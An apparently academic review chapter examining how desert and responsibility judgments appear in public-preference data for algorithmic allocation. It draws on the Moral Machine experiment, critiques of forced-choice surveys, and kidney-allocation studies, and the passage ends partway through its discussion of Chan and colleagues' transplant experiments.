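# Desert and responsibility judgments in public preferences for algorithmic allocation

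## Desert, responsibility and the path from survey answer to allocation rule

Machines that distribute harm or scarce treatment need a rule for choosing between people, and researchers have looked for one in public opinion. They describe two people, ask respondents which one the machine should favour, and fit a model to the answers. Many respondents favour the person who obeyed the rules, or the person who did not cause their own need. Philosophers have long debated such judgments, mostly in relation to courts, wages and hospitals. A program that takes its priorities from surveys will reproduce these judgments unless its designers exclude them.

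The Moral Machine, a large online experiment, presented the public with dilemmas like that of a self-driving car that can no longer stop and must hit either a pedestrian crossing lawfully or a jaywalker. Now suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who will probably die without it. They have the same prospects after a transplant, but one drank heavily before her kidneys failed and the other did not. Hospitals constantly face such choices. *Responsibility and Healthcare* (Davies, De Marco and colleagues, 2024) collects work on them, including a chapter in which Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues report that about 98,000 people are on the US kidney waiting list and around 20,000 kidneys become available each year.

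A respondent who spares the lawful pedestrian, or gives the kidney to the patient who did not drink, may be making a desert judgment, that is, judging that someone should get more or less priority because of past conduct. But the same choice could instead come from a belief that drinkers do worse after a transplant, or that the lawful pedestrian has the right of way. An algorithm that copies the choice without the reason behind it may give the wrong result in other cases.

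### Desert and its neighbours

Desert is what others owe a person because of what that person has done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* entry divides a typical desert claim into three parts: a deserver, the thing deserved, and a desert base, which is the feature that makes the person deserve it. A student, for example, deserves a high grade for excellent work. In the kidney case, the deserver is the patient, the thing deserved is a level of priority, and the base is the patient's history of heavy drinking or lack of one. Most of the controversy about desert concerns the base.

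Entitlement has a similar structure but depends on an institution. A customer with a valid guarantee is entitled to a refund whatever sort of person he is, and a vicious grandson may be entitled to an inheritance he does not deserve. In the car case, traffic law gives the pedestrian at a green light the right of way, so a respondent who spares her may be thinking of her entitlement and have no view about what the jaywalker deserves.

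Need is a separate consideration. A patient close to death needs a kidney more urgently than one who is stable on dialysis, whatever either of them did. The line between need and desert is less clear in philosophical usage. Several writers have held that what people deserve can depend only on things they are responsible for, but a child who falls ill through no fault of his own seems to deserve his parents' care. If that is right, illness can itself be a basis for desert. The narrower sense of desert, tied to conduct, is still the useful one for allocation, since otherwise every reason for treating someone would count as a reason of desert.

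There is more agreement that benefiting from something does not make a person deserve it. An innocent man does not deserve punishment even if punishing him would have good consequences. By the same reasoning, a patient who would live twenty years with a new kidney does not deserve it more than one who would live ten, though her greater benefit may be a good reason to choose her.

Equality can also conflict with desert. If Smith deserves 10 units of welfare and Jones deserves 20, giving them 15 each is equal but gives neither what he deserves. A kidney cannot be divided, so treating two patients equally would mean something like a coin toss, and a judgment that one of them deserves the kidney more is a reason not to decide by chance.

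### Causing an outcome and answering for it

The desert base in the kidney case is supposed to be the patient's own doing, which could mean either causal or moral responsibility. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if they brought it about, whether or not they are to blame, and morally responsible if they are answerable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry illustrates the difference with two examples. A young child can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements of moral responsibility. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect has caused the explosion, but that doesn't settle whether he is to blame for it.

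Philosophers usually hold that moral responsibility requires both control and knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* initially presents them as separate conditions, though some philosophers treat knowledge as part of control. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person must be aware that her conduct is wrong or need only be capable of recognizing it. For heavy drinkers, severe addiction may reduce control. A drinker who had never heard that alcohol can damage the kidneys lacked knowledge, and she has a stronger excuse if she had no way of finding out.

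In health care, responsibility judgments also depend on what the patient is being held responsible for. Davies and colleagues separate single acts, habits and outcomes. Smoking one cigar is not a habit, and a lifetime of smoking does not always lead to lung cancer. Two people who smoked equally may therefore differ only in luck, yet a rule that penalises smoking-related illness would affect only the one who became ill. Chan and colleagues asked participants separately whether a patient was responsible for the unhealthy behaviour, for the organ failure, and for not getting the organ. Someone might hold the patient responsible for the behaviour and still blame the doctor or the health system for the missed transplant.

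### Reasons from the past and from the future

Reasons for an allocation can be backward-looking, based on past conduct, or forward-looking, based on expected results such as survival after a transplant. Chan and colleagues class a violent criminal record as backward-looking. They class having dependants as forward-looking because it affects how many people a kidney will help.

A patient's drinking can give reasons based on the past or on the future. If past conduct counts against anyone, it counts against a man who drank heavily, fell ill and still drinks. His prospects count against him too, since continued drinking may damage the new kidney. A woman with the same history might have stopped drinking at diagnosis, have the same life expectancy as her rival for the organ, and support two young children. Her past still counts against her, but her future counts in her favour. A survey that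 includes only patients like the man cannot distinguish respondents who condemn past drinking from those who want the organ to last. Including patients like the woman can distinguish them, because in her case the two kinds of reason conflict.

Some forward-looking reasons concern a policy's effect on people other than the patient. Refusing livers to heavy drinkers, for example, might discourage others from drinking. Davies and colleagues point out that this defence can be challenged on empirical grounds, and that even a real deterrent effect might not justify the harm to the patient who goes without. Moritz Schlick gave an older philosophical version of the idea in 1930, arguing that asking who is responsible is only asking whom reward or punishment will work on. R. Jay Wallace objects to such accounts, arguing that blame is aimed at the person who did wrong, whereas a concern with good outcomes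 extends to anyone our responses might influence. On the definitions above, a respondent who disfavours jaywalkers so that pedestrians will learn to wait is not making a desert judgment.

### Two theories that put the drinker lower

Luck egalitarianism is the view that inequalities are unjust when they come from luck, and may be just when they come from choice. Its defenders rely on Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck, which Brouwer and Kloeg (2025) explain with his examples in *Luck egalitarianism*. If a stock you chose to buy falls in value, that is bad option luck, because you took a deliberate gamble. Being hit by an unpredictable meteorite is bad brute luck. Luck egalitarians commonly want governments to compensate only for the effects of brute luck. *From sufficient health to sufficient responsibility* applies the idea to deciding who gets a liver. Solomon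 drank heavily and refused his doctor's repeated offers of help in quitting, while Sunita contracted hepatitis B as a child. A straightforward luck egalitarian will lower Solomon's priority or deny that he has any claim of justice, because he could have declined the risk, even if he did nothing wicked. Many people find this too harsh, and the paper defends a milder position, in which responsibility can weaken a claim but never cancel it when the need is severe. Some luck egalitarians would consider responsibility only among people who have had equal opportunities, a condition that no real health care system meets.

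Retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer or lose something because of their wrong, is mainly a theory of criminal punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) entry, retributivists hold that people who culpably commit certain wrongs, above all serious crimes, deserve proportionate punishment; that imposing it is right or good regardless of any further benefit; and that nobody may punish people who don't deserve it or punish anyone more than they deserve. Moving the drinker down the list on these grounds also requires showing that heavy drinking is a culpable wrong and that a lower chance of a kidney is a fitting penalty for it. Neither looks easy to defend. Davies and colleagues know of nobody who has defended a retributive stance on health care, which they describe as the view that some people ought to suffer poor health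 even if helping them would cost us nothing. Their remark is evidence about published philosophy, and survey respondents may be more willing to take that stance.

Both theories can put the drinker second, so one has to vary the case to tell them apart. If another kidney arrives, the luck egalitarian has no reason to withhold it from the drinker, since treating him deprives nobody else, but a thoroughgoing retributivist still does. Chan and colleagues expect almost everyone to treat him. Brouwer and Kloeg use the example of a patient who got hurt rescuing a neighbour from a burning house. On many luck egalitarian accounts her injury is bad option luck, so luck egalitarians who hold this view need a further principle about which consequences of a choice people should bear. One candidate is that people should bear only the consequences they deserve, which brings desert back in. The retributivist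 doesn't have this problem, because the rescuer did nothing wrong. The jaywalker is harder for the retributivist to handle. He took a gamble, which is enough for a simple luck egalitarian to make him bear the consequences, but by the retributivist's own standard of proportion he can hardly deserve death for crossing at the wrong moment.

### From an answer to a rule

To turn survey answers into an allocation rule, designers choose the attributes, ask the questions, fit a model, combine people's preferences, and apply the result. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman and colleagues carried out all five steps for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors.

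An attribute is a described feature of a person, such as age or drinking, that a choice task varies. Leaving out an attribute is the simplest way to keep a desert judgment out, because respondents cannot penalise drinking if no profile mentions it. Freedman and colleagues let the public help choose the attributes by first asking which features were acceptable grounds for priority, and most people rejected race. They also cautioned that real use would require domain experts to help with this choice. The official US rules for allocating kidneys already make little reference to conduct. Chan and colleagues describe them as resting mainly on biological features and administrative matters such as waiting time. However, removing an attribute may not remove its influence if the data still contain a proxy, which is another recorded feature correlated with it.

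The next step is elicitation, the collecting of preferences or moral judgments by survey, choice task, interview or deliberation. What an answer can mean depends largely on the wording of the question. Respondents who are asked only to compare a drinker with an abstainer will make their own guesses about survival. In one experiment, Chan and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling participants that the patient had stopped the unhealthy behaviour, that relapse was unlikely, and that both patients had the same prospects of recovery and life expectancy. If participants believed this, any preference against the patient who once drank must rest on something other than expected survival. Designers can also ask for reasons, or let people discuss a case before answering, so that a desert judgment can change before it is recorded.

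Fitting a model turns choices into numbers. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score, and an option's share of the two scores predicts how often it wins a pairwise choice:

P(A wins against B) = score of A ÷ (score of A + score of B)

If 75 of 100 answers favour an abstainer over an otherwise identical heavy drinker, the ratio of their scores is 3 to 1. This ratio does not separate blame for past drinking from worry about the future. The desert judgment is also hard to remove at this point, because each profile has a single score that combines drinking, age and everything else.

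Pooling respondents also hides how their views differ. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) describes how Freedman and colleagues pooled every respondent's comparisons and estimated a single set of scores. A ratio of 3 to 1 could mean that each person leans moderately towards the abstainer, or that half always choose the abstainer while the other half, who think drinking irrelevant, choose at random. Pooling produces the same ratio in both cases. In the second, the people who choose at random lower the ratio but don't change which patient ranks higher.

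Applying the survey result can also discard the size of the public's preference. Freedman and colleagues used their weights only to break ties between solutions that achieved the maximum number of transplants, so a desert judgment could never reduce that number, though it could determine the outcome of a tie. Their simulations showed that the precise weights mattered little beyond the ordering of profiles, and *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* points out that such an algorithm will always save a patient with a higher-ranked profile over one with a lower-ranked profile. A public split 51 to 49 would produce the same rule as one split 99 to 1, and in a direct tie the drinker would lose every time. Designers could soften this with a weighted lottery, a suggestion Davies and colleagues credit to Shlomi Segall, which would leave the patient at fault with a smaller chance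 instead of none. They could also override the learned ordering wherever it depends on conduct.

### What a value learner should do

A value learner is a system that infers what it should aim at from people's choices, ratings or statements. The kidney program is a simple one. Its designers needed a source for its priorities, and the existing alternative was hardly neutral. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* describes the US national exchange as setting priorities by committee, in an opaque and ad hoc way. But a system that takes its priorities from the public also adopts the public's views about drinkers and jaywalkers, unless someone intervenes at one of the five steps.

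The designers could follow these judgments, either because the public is right about desert or because a public system should answer to the public even where it may be wrong. They could exclude the judgments, by removing the attributes at the start or overriding the result at the end. Or they could try to revise them, by asking people to reconsider with better information and time to argue, and learning from the answers they still give. Choosing between these options requires moral argument, but it also depends on how common such judgments are and what people have in mind when they make them.

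## The Moral Machine and the preference for law-abiding pedestrians

The largest set of public answers on this subject comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016 and asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) estimated the public's priorities from the choices of about 2.3 million people, who made 39.61 million decisions and came from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. On average, they spared pedestrians who were crossing legally over those crossing illegally. The website did not ask for reasons, so the result could reflect a judgment about desert or several other things. Later studies also cast doubt on whether forced choices show what people want from self-driving cars.

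### Two outcomes and no third option

Each dilemma showed two pictures, one in which the car stayed on course and killed one group, and one in which it swerved and killed a different group. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of twenty that included ordinary men and women, children, a baby in a stroller, doctors, executives, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Whoever the car hit was certain to die. Visitors could not have the car choose at random or ignore the differences between the groups.

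Awad and colleagues wanted to weigh nine factors against one another. Six concern the characters: species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. Three concern the situation: whether the car has to swerve, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each session contained 13 dilemmas, two for each character factor and one entirely random. The software then set the three situational factors at random, in addition to any contrast between the characters. A visitor might therefore see three girls crossing on red and three women crossing on green, but would hardly ever see a lawful pedestrian beside an otherwise identical jaywalker.

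The Moral Machine indicated lawfulness only by the colour of a crossing signal. Most comparisons of lawful and unlawful pedestrians used a road with an island in the middle, where one half of the crossing showed green and the other red. The pictures did not show whether the people crossing on red had seen the signal, or why they were crossing against it. According to the experiment's supplement, the software assigned signals without considering who was in each group, so a baby in a stroller or a dog could be on the unlawful side as easily as a grown man.

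The Moral Machine's visitors volunteered, and most were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers of American visitors to match census figures for age, gender, income and education, and the larger effects barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but it assumes that, for example, older women who play a moral game online answer like those who don't.

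### From clicks to a number

To summarise the choices, Awad and colleagues used the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the change in the probability of being chosen when one attribute changes, averaged over all the others. Here, being chosen means being spared:

AMCE for lawfulness = P(spared if crossing legally) − P(spared if crossing illegally)

"The Moral Machine Experiment" measured this preference using only the dilemmas in which one group of pedestrians crossed legally and the other illegally. Each dilemma became two rows of data, one per group, with a 1 if the group lived and a 0 if it died. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the average of the lawful rows minus the average of the unlawful rows. A simple linear regression gives the same difference and also accounts for the dependence between answers from the same visitor.

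One set of answers can yield an effect for each attribute. Suppose 80 of 100 respondents spare lawful women over jaywalking men, and 60 of another 100 spare lawful men over jaywalking women. Respondents then spare the lawful group in 140 of 200 cases (70%) and the jaywalkers in 60 (30%), so the AMCE for lawfulness is 0.40. They spare the women in 120 cases (60%) and the men in 80 (40%), so the AMCE for gender is 0.20.

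Exactly one group survives each dilemma, so the AMCE is twice the share of choices that favour the preferred group, minus one. Awad and colleagues report an AMCE of 0.49 for young over old characters, which means the young survived about three-quarters of the time. They plot the effect of lawfulness but give no figure for it. It is the fourth largest of the nine effects, after species, number of lives and age, and the country estimates are plotted on an axis marked from 0.25 to 0.45. If the worldwide value is around 0.35, lawful pedestrians survived in roughly two-thirds of the dilemmas that set them against unlawful ones.

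The ranking of age above lawfulness depends partly on how the researchers built the dilemmas. Every dilemma about age set younger people against older ones, but every dilemma about lawfulness also included another contrast that could favor the opposite choice. Awad and colleagues expected that giving equal weight to dilemmas with similar groups on both sides would halve the effects of age and four other character attributes, and increase the effect of lawfulness. If so, the effect of age would fall to about 0.25, and the effect of lawfulness might exceed it.

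As with the pooled kidney comparisons, the average does not show how many people care whether a pedestrian is obeying the law. An AMCE of 0.35 could arise if everyone moderately favored lawful pedestrians, or if 35% of people always spared them and the rest split evenly.

The preference does not appear to be confined to one political or religious group. Awad and colleagues took the 492,921 visitors who completed a demographic survey and split them by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. Both sides of every split favoured law-abiding pedestrians on average.

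### The criminal between the cat and the dog

Awad and colleagues included the criminal, along with some other characters, mainly to make the dilemmas less repetitive, and they left him out of their measure of social status. They also calculated how each character fared when it appeared alone, compared with an ordinary adult man or woman. A girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than the adult's. The cat ranked last, at 0.16 lower, and the criminal ranked second to last, just below the dog. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, cited the priority of dogs over criminals as an example of the unethical actions that respondents recommended.

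The ranking compares criminals and dogs only indirectly, because the researchers compared each of them separately with an ordinary adult rather than asking people to choose between the two. A low rank also doesn't necessarily reflect condemnation, since old women and old men came just above the dog and nobody thinks being old is a fault.

Still, the criminal was the only human who ranked below a pet, and traffic cannot explain his position because his crimes had nothing to do with the crossing or the brakes. Respondents may have thought that he deserved less protection because of what he had done. They may also have thought that he contributed little to society, since the experiment's designers grouped him with the homeless person among characters of low perceived social value. Or they may have had a forward-looking reason, expecting him to commit more crimes if he lived. The icon was consistent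 with all three reasons, and it did not show what he had done or whether he had already served a sentence for it.

### Alike across regions, different across countries

Awad and colleagues calculated all nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, and grouped countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some territories under French influence. The clusters differed considerably on several factors. For instance, respondents in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians was about equally strong in all three clusters. The only other preference shared to the same extent was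 a weak one for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

Yet the preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians was stronger in richer countries (a rank correlation of 0.34 with the logarithm of GDP per person) and in countries that score higher on the World Bank's rule-of-law indicator (0.30). Cluster averages hide this variation because each cluster contains both rich and poor countries, such as Japan and Pakistan in the Eastern cluster.

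The differences between countries are modest. Awad and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in the rule of law goes with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in the preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians. The rank correlation between the two is 0.30, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation in countries' rankings. People in countries with weak institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, but on average they still preferred to spare law-abiding pedestrians. The researchers presume that this tolerance comes from living where people often break rules and authorities seldom punish them, but they did not test this explanation. Also, people who visit such a website may differ from their compatriots more in some countries than in others.

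### Letting people choose equal treatment

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected that the Moral Machine could not detect a wish for equality because it never offered equality as an answer. A respondent who thinks a car should ignore gender still has to choose whether it kills the men or the women. If she leans even slightly one way, the experiment records a preference for unequal treatment that she might reject as a policy.

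Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested this with 2,352 people from American and British samples that roughly matched their national populations. They asked eight separate questions about how to program cars, one per factor, instead of using composite scenarios, and left out the choice between humans and pets. They randomly assigned 1,129 people to choose between two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other 1,223 could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

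In the two-option condition, the results closely matched the Moral Machine's. When forced to choose, 87.7% of respondents saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. Gender was among the weaker effects in the Moral Machine, and a large majority for women in a forced choice can reflect a weak preference. When people have nothing else to go on, nearly everyone who leans slightly towards women will choose them, so a single forced question cannot distinguish a slight preference from a strong one.

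When Americans and Britons could say that a car should treat two groups of people equally, equal treatment was their most common answer to seven of the eight questions, including the one about law-abiding and law-breaking pedestrians. The exception was whether to save more lives or fewer.

The equal option may have been more appealing because, unlike the first two, it did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore rewrote it in their second study, so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the victims' personal features. They surveyed 843 Americans from an online panel. Most still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But 53.1% now chose to spare law-abiders over law-breakers, which Bigman and Gray describe as the only substantial departure from their first study.

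Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the bare majority is compatible with an even split, and this panel was a convenience sample. The difference between lawfulness and the other attributes is much more certain. At most 46.9% wanted the car to ignore lawfulness, while 92.6% wanted it to ignore gender, and chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide.

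One possible explanation is that the new wording changed the question. Treating lives equally suggests that they have equal worth, and someone can accept that a jaywalker's life is worth as much as anyone's but still think his conduct should count when only one person can live. That view is incompatible with deciding without considering his conduct. Respondents who hold it could therefore have chosen equality in the first study and the law-abider in the second without changing their minds. However, the samples also differed, and no one asked the same people both questions.

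The principles that Bigman and Gray appeal to also fit gender and status better than conduct. They cite the US Constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in support of equal treatment across demographic features and identities. They then imagine a Moral Machine that makes people choose between black and white pedestrians. The results might show racial bias, but it wouldn't follow that anyone wanted racist cars. This argument is persuasive for race, gender and status. It is less persuasive for crossing on red, because many people who reject discrimination by identity think it fair to treat people differently for their acts.

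In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One would make its decisions on structural features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to act. The other would also use personal features, such as age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the structural car. This supports the main complaint about the Moral Machine but provides little evidence about attitudes to jaywalkers. Bigman and Gray do not mention lawfulness in describing either car, and respondents could not choose features individually, so someone who wanted cars to consider lawfulness but not gender could not express that preference.

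### The sliders

In a reply that *Nature* printed with the criticism, Awad and colleagues concede that respondents had no way to state a preference for equality, but add that respondents could have acted on one. Every dilemma varied at least two factors, so a respondent who thought age irrelevant could always have decided on other grounds. If millions had done this, the measured effect of age would have been near zero.

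They also objected to the wording of the equal option. They argued that it could just as accurately have described a car that indiscriminately kills children and elderly people, and that fewer respondents would have chosen it. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in their second study, they noted, support for equality fell by between 16 and 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

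The main evidence came from previously unpublished Moral Machine data. After finishing a session, visitors could open a page with nine sliders and set how important each factor should be. The midpoint meant equal treatment. More than 99% of the visitors who saw this page moved at least one slider, which left 585,531 sets of answers. Visitors had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but set the slider for status to equal treatment. Equal treatment was also the most common setting for four weak preferences (for inaction, pedestrians, the fit and women). Four strong preferences remained: for humans, more lives, the young and pedestrians who cross legally.

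For lawfulness, the slider responses are the best evidence against the claim that forced choice created the preference. Respondents could have chosen equal treatment by moving a slider to the middle, but the most common position was elsewhere. However, each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on the choices they had just made, and people often stay close to a starting point they are given. The pattern held when Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis using only visitors who had moved the slider in question, though those who moved it only slightly could still have been influenced by where it started. Visitors may also have wanted to appear consistent with the 13 forced choices they had just made.

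Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that "equality" is ambiguous. They prefer the term "impartiality", meaning that certain features of the victims have no influence on the decision. Impartiality only rules out reasons, so a car that ignores whether people are men or women still needs a rule for choosing whom to hit, such as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between the groups.

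Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants dilemmas about gender, status and age, each with one of these three rules as the impartial option. Participants chose the impartial option 68% of the time. They chose it most often when it meant staying on course (76%) and least often when it meant alternating (61%). They chose it about 90% of the time in the gender dilemmas but only 41% in the age dilemmas, whereas 77% of respondents in Bigman and Gray's first study had wanted the young and old treated equally. Paulo and colleagues suspect that part of this difference arose because their participants had to accept a concrete rule rather than a vague promise of equal treatment, but they warn that the studies are hard to compare. If they are right, support for treating jaywalkers equally in the first study might also have been lower had respondents been told what the car would do.

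### What the lawfulness question measures

The preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians therefore looks more robust than the preferences for sparing women or executives, but the experiments do not establish why people hold it. A respondent might think that the jaywalker deserves less protection, blame him for creating the danger, or want cars to support a useful traffic rule. All three reasons favor the law-abiding pedestrian in the typical case, but they can support different choices in other cases.

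If desert explains the choice, the jaywalker's wrongdoing weakens his claim to be spared, perhaps only in that he has less reason to complain when someone has to die. Lawfulness should then matter a great deal for competent adults and hardly at all for babies and dogs, who cannot be at fault. The AMCE averages over all of them, but the individual decisions are public, so anyone could compare the effect for groups of adults with the effect for groups that contain only an infant or a pet. If the effect were equally large for infants and pets, desert could not be the whole explanation.

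Paulo and colleagues suggest that people might reject impartiality in jaywalking cases because some of those at risk might be personally responsible for causing the dilemma, and they call for systematic tests. This explanation is hard to apply to the Moral Machine's own scenarios, where the immediate cause of the danger is a brake failure that no pedestrian brought about. The jaywalkers' presence does leave the car without a safe path, but so does the lawful pedestrians' presence, since the car could avoid killing anyone if either group were off the road. Causal responsibility alone therefore does not distinguish the two groups. They differ because the jaywalkers should not have been crossing, which is a judgment about the rule they broke. A respondent could still hold the jaywalkers morally responsible for taking a foreseeable risk, since they could tell from the signal that traffic might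 be coming, even if they had no reason to expect a car without brakes.

The third explanation is the closest to the researchers' own. In the supplement, Awad and colleagues interpret a stronger tendency to spare lawful pedestrians as a sign of greater respect for formal rules, or of a belief that the rules are legitimate. Such respondents might reason that crossings work only if people can rely on the signals, and that cars should protect those who do. They might also want to discourage jaywalking, although a policy that applies only when a car's brakes fail seems unlikely to change how anyone crosses the street. Or they may be thinking only of the lawful pedestrian's right to cross. The format of the later questions encourages this kind of reasoning. Bigman and Gray asked a policy question, how people should program cars, and the figure in Awad and colleagues' reply labels the lawfulness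 slider "Upholding the law".

The country-level correlation with the rule of law does not favor this explanation over the others, because all of them predict it. On this explanation, people should care more about rules where rules work. Where almost everybody crosses on red, doing so is barely a wrong, so a respondent concerned with desert has little reason to think the jaywalker deserves worse. Drivers there also expect people in the road at any time, so a jaywalker is less to blame for the danger.

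Varying one detail of the scenario at a time would help show why respondents prefer to spare law-abiding pedestrians. If someone pushes a man into the road against the signal, he is still in the way but not at fault, so a preference against him could not rest on desert. If the signal has been stuck on red all day, obeying it serves little purpose, so respondents who care about useful rules should be more lenient. If the public would never learn how the car makes its decisions, disfavouring jaywalkers could not deter jaywalking, but desert would matter as much as before. The original experiment includes none of these variations. They would be especially useful to a designer who wants to apply its results to kidney allocation, because a preference for orderly traffic does not carry over to a transplant list, while a general belief that people should answer for their conduct might.

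### What the researchers want done with the answers

Awad and colleagues write that policymakers should not necessarily follow public opinion, even on sparing children, where it was strong. But they say officials who give children no special status, as Germany's 2017 guidelines on automated driving would imply, will have to explain why and should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child. They consult the public largely because people won't buy self-driving cars, or tolerate them on the roads, if they find the cars' ethics repugnant. They also warn that their sample is not representative enough for policymakers to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

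"The Moral Machine Experiment" proposes three preferences as starting points for an international discussion: sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Lawfulness is not among them. The paper describes whether jaywalkers should have the same protection as people who cross legally as an open and neglected question. Its supplement cautions that universal rules will be hard to establish because societies differ in how much they value rule-following.

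One passage in their conclusion goes further, describing machine ethics as an opportunity for a community to decide what is right and wrong and then make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". That aim is reasonable for preferences people have settled on after discussion, but harder to defend for clicks on a pair of cartoons, and they themselves present the experiment as a way to begin a conversation. Their reply to Bigman and Gray is even more cautious. After seeing visitors favour executives in the dilemmas and then reject that bias on the sliders, they advise watching for other gaps between what people choose and what they would endorse.

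Bigman and Gray doubt that totals of forced choices show how people want cars to behave. They propose the simple technical remedy of building cars that ignore gender, age and social class, or cannot detect them at all. Lawfulness is harder to exclude this way, because a car has to read traffic signals to drive. If designers want the car to disregard who was crossing on red, they will have to write that into its decision rule.

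## How the public ranks patients judged responsible for their illness

The Moral Machine left its visitors' reasons unclear, but researchers who ask about transplants can specify what a patient did, what he knew and how long he is likely to live. *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?* (Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2024, in Davies et al., eds.) reports two such experiments. Most participants ranked the patient with an unhealthy history second, even after reading that both patients had the same prospects. Older surveys mostly found the same ranking, but their findings differ on whether patients lose priority because they caused their illness or because respondents disapprove of them as people.

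### The behaviour, the disease and the missed kidney

For the first experiment, Chan and colleagues recruited 200 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and kept the 188 who passed an attention check. Participants read about two patients, A and B, who both needed the only available kidney. The transplant would almost certainly succeed, and the other patient would stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. The only difference between the patients was B's history of drug abuse, heavy drinking, smoking or unhealthy eating, and A always received the kidney because of that history. Participants then rated, on a five-point scale, whether B was responsible for the behaviour, for the organ failure and for not being selected. They saw each behaviour twice, once where B stopped on hearing the diagnosis and once where B continued.

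When B stopped, participants held him less responsible for missing the transplant, by 0.79 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.91). The drop was similar for all four behaviours. In the drinking case, 75% held B responsible for missing the transplant if he carried on, and 12% said he was not responsible. If he stopped, the figures were 52% and 27%, so people who held him responsible still outnumbered those who didn't by about two to one.

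Chan and colleagues found no statistically significant change in judged responsibility for the behaviour or the disease. This is the result to expect if participants reasoned carefully, since B had already drunk and fallen ill. Nothing he did later could change how that happened, though the decision about the kidney had not yet been made.

However, average ratings of responsibility for the disease also fell when B stopped, by about a third of a point across the four behaviours, while ratings of responsibility for the behaviour fell by less than a tenth of a point. The researchers' test sorted participants into three broad groups (responsible, neutral and not responsible), which can hide small shifts. They also ran a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its possible causal routes. It attributed about a sixth of the total effect to a change in responsibility for the disease. Some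 participants apparently judged B less responsible for getting ill because he later stopped.

The first experiment cannot show whether participants were thinking about desert, because a transplant was also less likely to succeed in a patient who continued the behaviour. Participants also only commented on a decision already made in A's favour, rather than making one themselves.

### Equal prospects and a choice of three

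In the second experiment, participants themselves chose whether to give the kidney to A, give it to B or pick at random. Depending on the scenario, A had never drunk heavily, never abused drugs or never smoked. B had done so frequently but had since stopped. His doctor thought a relapse unlikely, and his prospects were as good as A's. Of 520 recruits, 445 passed all three attention checks.

Chan and colleagues divided participants into three groups and gave each a different account of what the patients had known. In the Knowledge group, both patients had known that the behaviour could cause kidney failure. In the Access group, neither had known, but they could easily have found out, and most people around them knew. In the No-Access group, neither had known, they had no easy way to find out, and most people around them didn't know either.

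The table averages the answers over the three behaviours. The ratings run from 1 to 7, and 4 is neutral.

| | Knowledge | Access | No-Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the kidney to A | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| Chose at random | 23% | 28% | 37% |
| Gave the kidney to B | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| B was responsible for the behaviour | 5.95 | 5.96 | 5.93 |
| B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.39 | 5.15 | 4.98 |
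| B's own fault if A gets the kidney | 5.13 | 4.77 | 4.57 |
| Unfair to decide by B's behaviour | 3.81 | 3.92 | 3.96 |

Between 61% and 74.5% of participants chose A and between 20% and 37% chose a random draw, depending on the behaviour and the group. The kind of behaviour made no significant difference, and drug abusers fared no worse than smokers.

Participants could choose an equal chance, an option the Moral Machine did not offer, but most rejected it. The preference for A is therefore unlikely to be a weak one that a forced choice exaggerated.

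More surprisingly, participants were neutral on average about whether it would be unfair for a doctor to base the decision on B's behaviour. Their answers varied widely, so the average probably combines people who saw nothing wrong with it and people who objected. Some participants may also have felt that A had the better claim but not wanted doctors to act on such feelings. A designer who collected only the participants' choices would miss that reservation.

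### Knowing the risk and being able to find out

Participants' ratings of fault depended mainly on whether B had known the risk. The Knowledge group, in which B knew, blamed B significantly more for missing the kidney than either of the other groups did. Blame did not differ significantly between the Access group, in which B could easily have learned the risk but hadn't, and the No-Access group, in which B had no easy way to learn it. However, the Access group gave A the kidney almost exactly as often as the Knowledge group did, and only the No-Access group was noticeably more willing to give B a chance.

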